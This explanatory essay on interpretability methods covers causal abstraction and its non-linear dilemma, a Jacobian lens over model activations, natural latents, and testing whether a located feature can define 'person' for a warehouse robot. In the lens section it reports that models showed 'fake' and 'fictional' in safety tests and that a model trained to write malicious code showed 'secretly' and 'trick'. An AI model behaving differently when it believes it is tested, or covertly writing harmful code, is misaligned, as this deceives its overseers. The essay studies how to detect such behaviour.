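*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small task in which a network sees two pairs of items. The network must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. AABB and ABCD are therefore "yes", and AABC is "no". One candidate algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

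| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AABC | Same | Different | No |
| Second input, ABCC | Different | Same | No |
| Base, with the first-pair value from ABCC | Different | Different | Yes |

The predicted answer after the swap is "yes", although both inputs give "no" on their own. If the swapped activations stored only the final answer, the network would still output "no", which would refute the claim.

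The right activations may not belong to any single neuron. Let a be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, let b do the same for the second pair, and suppose the network stores them in two neurons as

h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2.

The network checks whether a equals b. The base input has a = 1 and b = 0, so its neurons hold (0.71, 0.71). The second input has a = 0 and b = 1, so its neurons hold (0.71, −0.71). Copying the first neuron's value from the second input into the base changes nothing. Copying the second neuron's value makes the base's neurons identical to the second input's, so the network outputs "no". Neither swap replaces a alone, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ that converts the neurons' values into more convenient coordinates, swap there, and convert back. Here φ recovers a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Replacing the base's a with 0 gives a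 = b = 0, so both neurons become 0 and the network outputs "yes".

### When any algorithm fits any network

In this example φ just rotates the coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated, and Sutter and colleagues prove that this makes it worthless as a test. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite.
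- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map φ that makes the algorithm a perfect causal abstraction of the network, for all swaps between values that actual inputs produce. Roughly, since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough φ can compute from them everything the algorithm would compute from the input. Since the activations can also produce any output, φ can match the algorithm's required answer to activations that yield it. The map then contains the algorithm, regardless of how the network performs the task.

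In experiments on the four-item task, a flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy with networks whose weights were still random. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on completing sentences, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet a map with eight layers matched the model to the proposed algorithm nearly perfectly at every stage, even before training. Linear maps broadly followed the model's progress and came close to a perfect match only once training was complete.

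The overfitting became clear when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, because the flexible map no longer worked on them. A swap that succeeds only on names the map has already seen is evidence about the map rather than the network. In the warehouse, engineers should likewise fit φ on some workers and test it on others.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps in a case like this but say they can't justify the preference formally. It has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although they had found one in small networks that repeat sequences. Most searches use linear maps, though, which may partly explain why they hadn't found one in a large model.

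### Words a model is ready to say

A method from 2026 avoids fitting a map to each concept. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their instrument the Jacobian lens and build it as follows:

1. They take the activations h at some layer and calculate how a tiny change in them would alter the activations in the final layer, at the same word and at all later ones.
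2. They average this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for the layer.
3. They multiply J by the model's output matrix W, which normally converts final activations into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

For any activation h, the lens computes softmax(W · norm(J h)), where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the activation disposes the model to say on average across contexts, even if it says something else this time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

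Gurnee and colleagues also intervene by exchanging the strengths of two words in an activation while leaving everything else unchanged. This is a swap in the sense of causal abstraction, but with directions chosen in advance. They report that a model with these representations suppressed still produces fluent text but does poorly on more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model that its developers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

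This is better evidence of use than a probe gives, and it doesn't depend on labels. But the lens grounds a direction in the model's vocabulary, so it can't be more accurate about the warehouse than the model's own use of words. If the model learned to say "safe" whenever a human judge would, the direction for "safe" would track the judge's verdict, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Unless researchers extend it, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single vocabulary items, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues say that most of the model's features lie outside the part it reveals. An engineer who sees no sign of "person" in the lens therefore can't conclude that the model hasn't detected a person.

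### Will different learners find the same concepts?

All these methods would be easier to trust if the structure of the world led any capable learner to acquire certain concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, most details of a physical system matter only nearby, a small summary captures what matters elsewhere, and a wide variety of minds will converge on roughly the same summaries. For example, the positions of individual molecules in a tank affect their neighbours, but someone across the room needs to know only the temperature.

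Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise version of part of this idea. Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with hidden variables, or latents, of their own. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's latent, whatever Bob's turns out to be, so that anyone who knew Bob's could in principle work out hers. Two conditions matter:

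- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A latent that satisfies both is called a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, make identical predictions about them, and use latents that satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her latent is natural.

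One direction of the proof starts from redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each reveal Λ. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must determine Λ. The other direction starts from a Λ that is a function of every latent Bob could choose. He could choose X₁ itself, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂, and he could equally choose X₂. Λ must therefore be a function of each part alone, which is redundancy.

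The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She starts out considering every bias equally likely. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair, and seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

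For the warehouse, let X₁ and X₂ be the images from two cameras at opposite ends of an aisle. "A person is in the aisle" is redundant if either image alone is enough to tell whether it is true. It isn't a mediator, because the images also share other information, such as the colour of the person's coat and the brightness of the lights. But the first half of the proof uses only redundancy on Alice's side, so any model that fully explains what the two images have in common must contain the information about the person. If a pallet hides a crouching worker from one camera, redundancy fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

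The guarantee also doesn't limit how hard the translation can be. Bob may use the raw image from the first camera as his latent. "Person" is then a function of Bob's latent, but computing that function means recognising people in images, the problem the engineers started with. Sutter and colleagues found another form of this difficulty with unrestricted maps. Wentworth and Lorell expect that learners with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that suffice, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof.

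As evidence of convergence, they point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless babies already divided up the world much as adults do. They also cite the human-readable features found in language models, the successful merging of separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues which suggests that different networks come to represent things similarly.

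The orbit experiments give mixed evidence on whether networks learn the same concepts. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of orbits, and a change in memory alone made one rely more on forces and another more on ellipses. Each network also encoded the other's concept fairly well, with an R² of about 0.9, so a rough translation existed. The Othello networks tended to lump together boards with the same legal moves, so they used a coarser concept than a human player's. Learners probably converge on what their task requires and differ on the rest. A safety specification may well depend on distinctions the task doesn't require, such as the difference between a worker and a dummy.

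The assumption that two models make identical predictions is also hard to satisfy, because their predictions can match on almost every frame of the warehouse video but differ on the few that show someone lying on the floor.

### When a located feature could serve as a definition

Engineers can use a feature inside a network as the definition of "person" only if it tracks people, causes the network's behaviour towards them, and continues to do both in conditions other than those used to find it.

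A feature that only tracks people is a detector, which may be all the engineers want. They could use it as a specification network and measure its errors. They need the causal condition when they want to explain or predict the controller. No solver can check every image for a large video model, and a feature that only accompanies braking in the test recordings may not do so elsewhere.

A feature that causes braking but doesn't track people is no better. Swapping the "vest" feature into an image of an empty aisle might stop the robot every time, and the engineers would have found a real cause of its behaviour but mislabelled it "person". To tell the two concepts apart, they need recordings of people without vests and of vests without people, such as a vest hanging on a hook.

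A probe could read the Othello board from the network's internal representation, and altering that representation changed the predicted moves as the rules of the game require. The representation did poorly in new conditions, because networks that had learned the game didn't rely on the board when they had to learn something else about the game. Autoencoder features also did worse than plain probes in new conditions, and the flexible alignment maps failed there too. On present evidence, a linear probe that also passes swap tests is the best candidate for the robot.

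Testing it is laborious but feasible. If the engineers try 300 swaps, using people, clothing and lighting that played no part in finding the feature, and all have the predicted effect, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such cases is below about 1%. Like the classifier's error rates, that figure holds only for similar cases. It also holds only for the network they tested, because retraining can move a concept to a different direction or merge it with another, so they would have to repeat the tests after each update.
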